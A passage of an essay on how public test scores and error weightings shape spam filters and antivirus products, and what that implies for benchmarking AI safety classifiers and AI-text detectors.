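A developer can also cap false positives before release. The developers of SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, weighted its rules so that the default threshold would block roughly one legitimate email in 2,500, and accepted the spam missed as a result, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file*. Any developer could make this choice about a product's default, even with no competitor to avoid.

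### Do public scores push vendors together?

A combined score can remove the incentive to specialise if customers rely on it. Virus Bulletin's formula counts one percentage point of false positives as much as five points of missed spam, so customers who buy the highest-scoring filter all act as if they gave false positives a weight of five sixths. Every vendor then has reason to work on the same things, as in the earlier version of Kumar's model where customers agree on how bad each error is. A vendor gains five times as much from cutting its FP rate as from an equal cut in misses, until it has no false positives left. The spam results fit this pattern, with most products at zero false positives and small differences in misses.

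In 2011 Virus Bulletin plotted anti-spam products' detection rates against their false-positive rates and said products should aim for the corner with high detection and few false positives, according to Global Security Mag's *23 anti-spam solutions win VBSpam award*. Virus Bulletin later raised the award's pass mark from 97 to 98 (2013).

The testers admit that their weights are a matter of judgement. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review November 2012* (2012) says there is "no objective justification" for the weight of five, and Răileanu and Luca stress that customers differ in the balance they want. AV-Comparatives says expert users who worry less about false alarms can rely on the protection rate alone. An award can't reflect these differences, so a vendor that served an unusual group of customers well might still fail the test.

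If tests measure only one type of error, vendors could converge on a worse balance between false positives and false negatives. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) says that a vendor can get a high malware score without effort if it accepts enough false positives, and that false-alarm tests are needed to stop vendors designing products just to do well in tests. By the same reasoning, a popular benchmark that reported only how many attacks a safety classifier caught would reward vendors for flagging too much.

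None of these sources compares similar markets with and without public scores, so the evidence that scores caused the clustering is circumstantial. Better technology would also move vendors toward low rates of both errors. Safety classifiers already show a similar pattern on plain requests, although they have no award as established as Virus Bulletin's.

Vendors may also make similar errors because they copy each other's verdicts. AV-Comparatives reports that vendors increasingly defend a false alarm by pointing out that other vendors' products flag the same file. In March, eight of the 13 engines flagged the same harmless program, Thinkgrinder. Copying would lead to similar errors even if nobody published scores.

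### How far the comparison carries over

A tester of safety classifiers couldn't use the spam formula unchanged, because harmful requests are much rarer than spam. If half of a company's email is spam, a weight of five on the false-positive rate means that blocking one legitimate email counts as much as missing five spam emails. If 1% of requests to a chatbot are harmful, the same weight means that one miss counts as much as about 20 false positives, or about 400 if only 0.05% are harmful. A single published score would therefore suit some products but be badly wrong for others, and vendors competing for it would build that mistake into their default settings.

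Spam and malware are also easier to learn from than harmful chatbot requests. Spammers send near-identical emails to thousands of people, so a filter company can spot a campaign in one customer's mail and protect its other customers. People usually send harmful requests to a chatbot privately and in their own words. Safety-classifier vendors may therefore be slower to reduce false positives and false negatives together, and so face a trade-off between them for longer.

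When a spam filter or antivirus product misses something, the buyer usually suffers, because the spam lands in their mailbox or the malware runs on their computer. The low miss rates in these markets are therefore weak evidence of what vendors will do when a miss hurts a third party, as often happens when a safety classifier misses a harmful request.

With AI-text detectors, false positives are the errors that can hurt outsiders. A school buys the detector, but a wrongly accused student bears much of the harm. All three commercial products still had false-positive rates below 1% at a threshold of 0.5, which suggests that vendors don't always neglect errors that hurt outsiders. One likely reason is that an accused student knows about the accusation and can complain to the school, while the victim of a fraud planned with a chatbot's help can rarely do the same.
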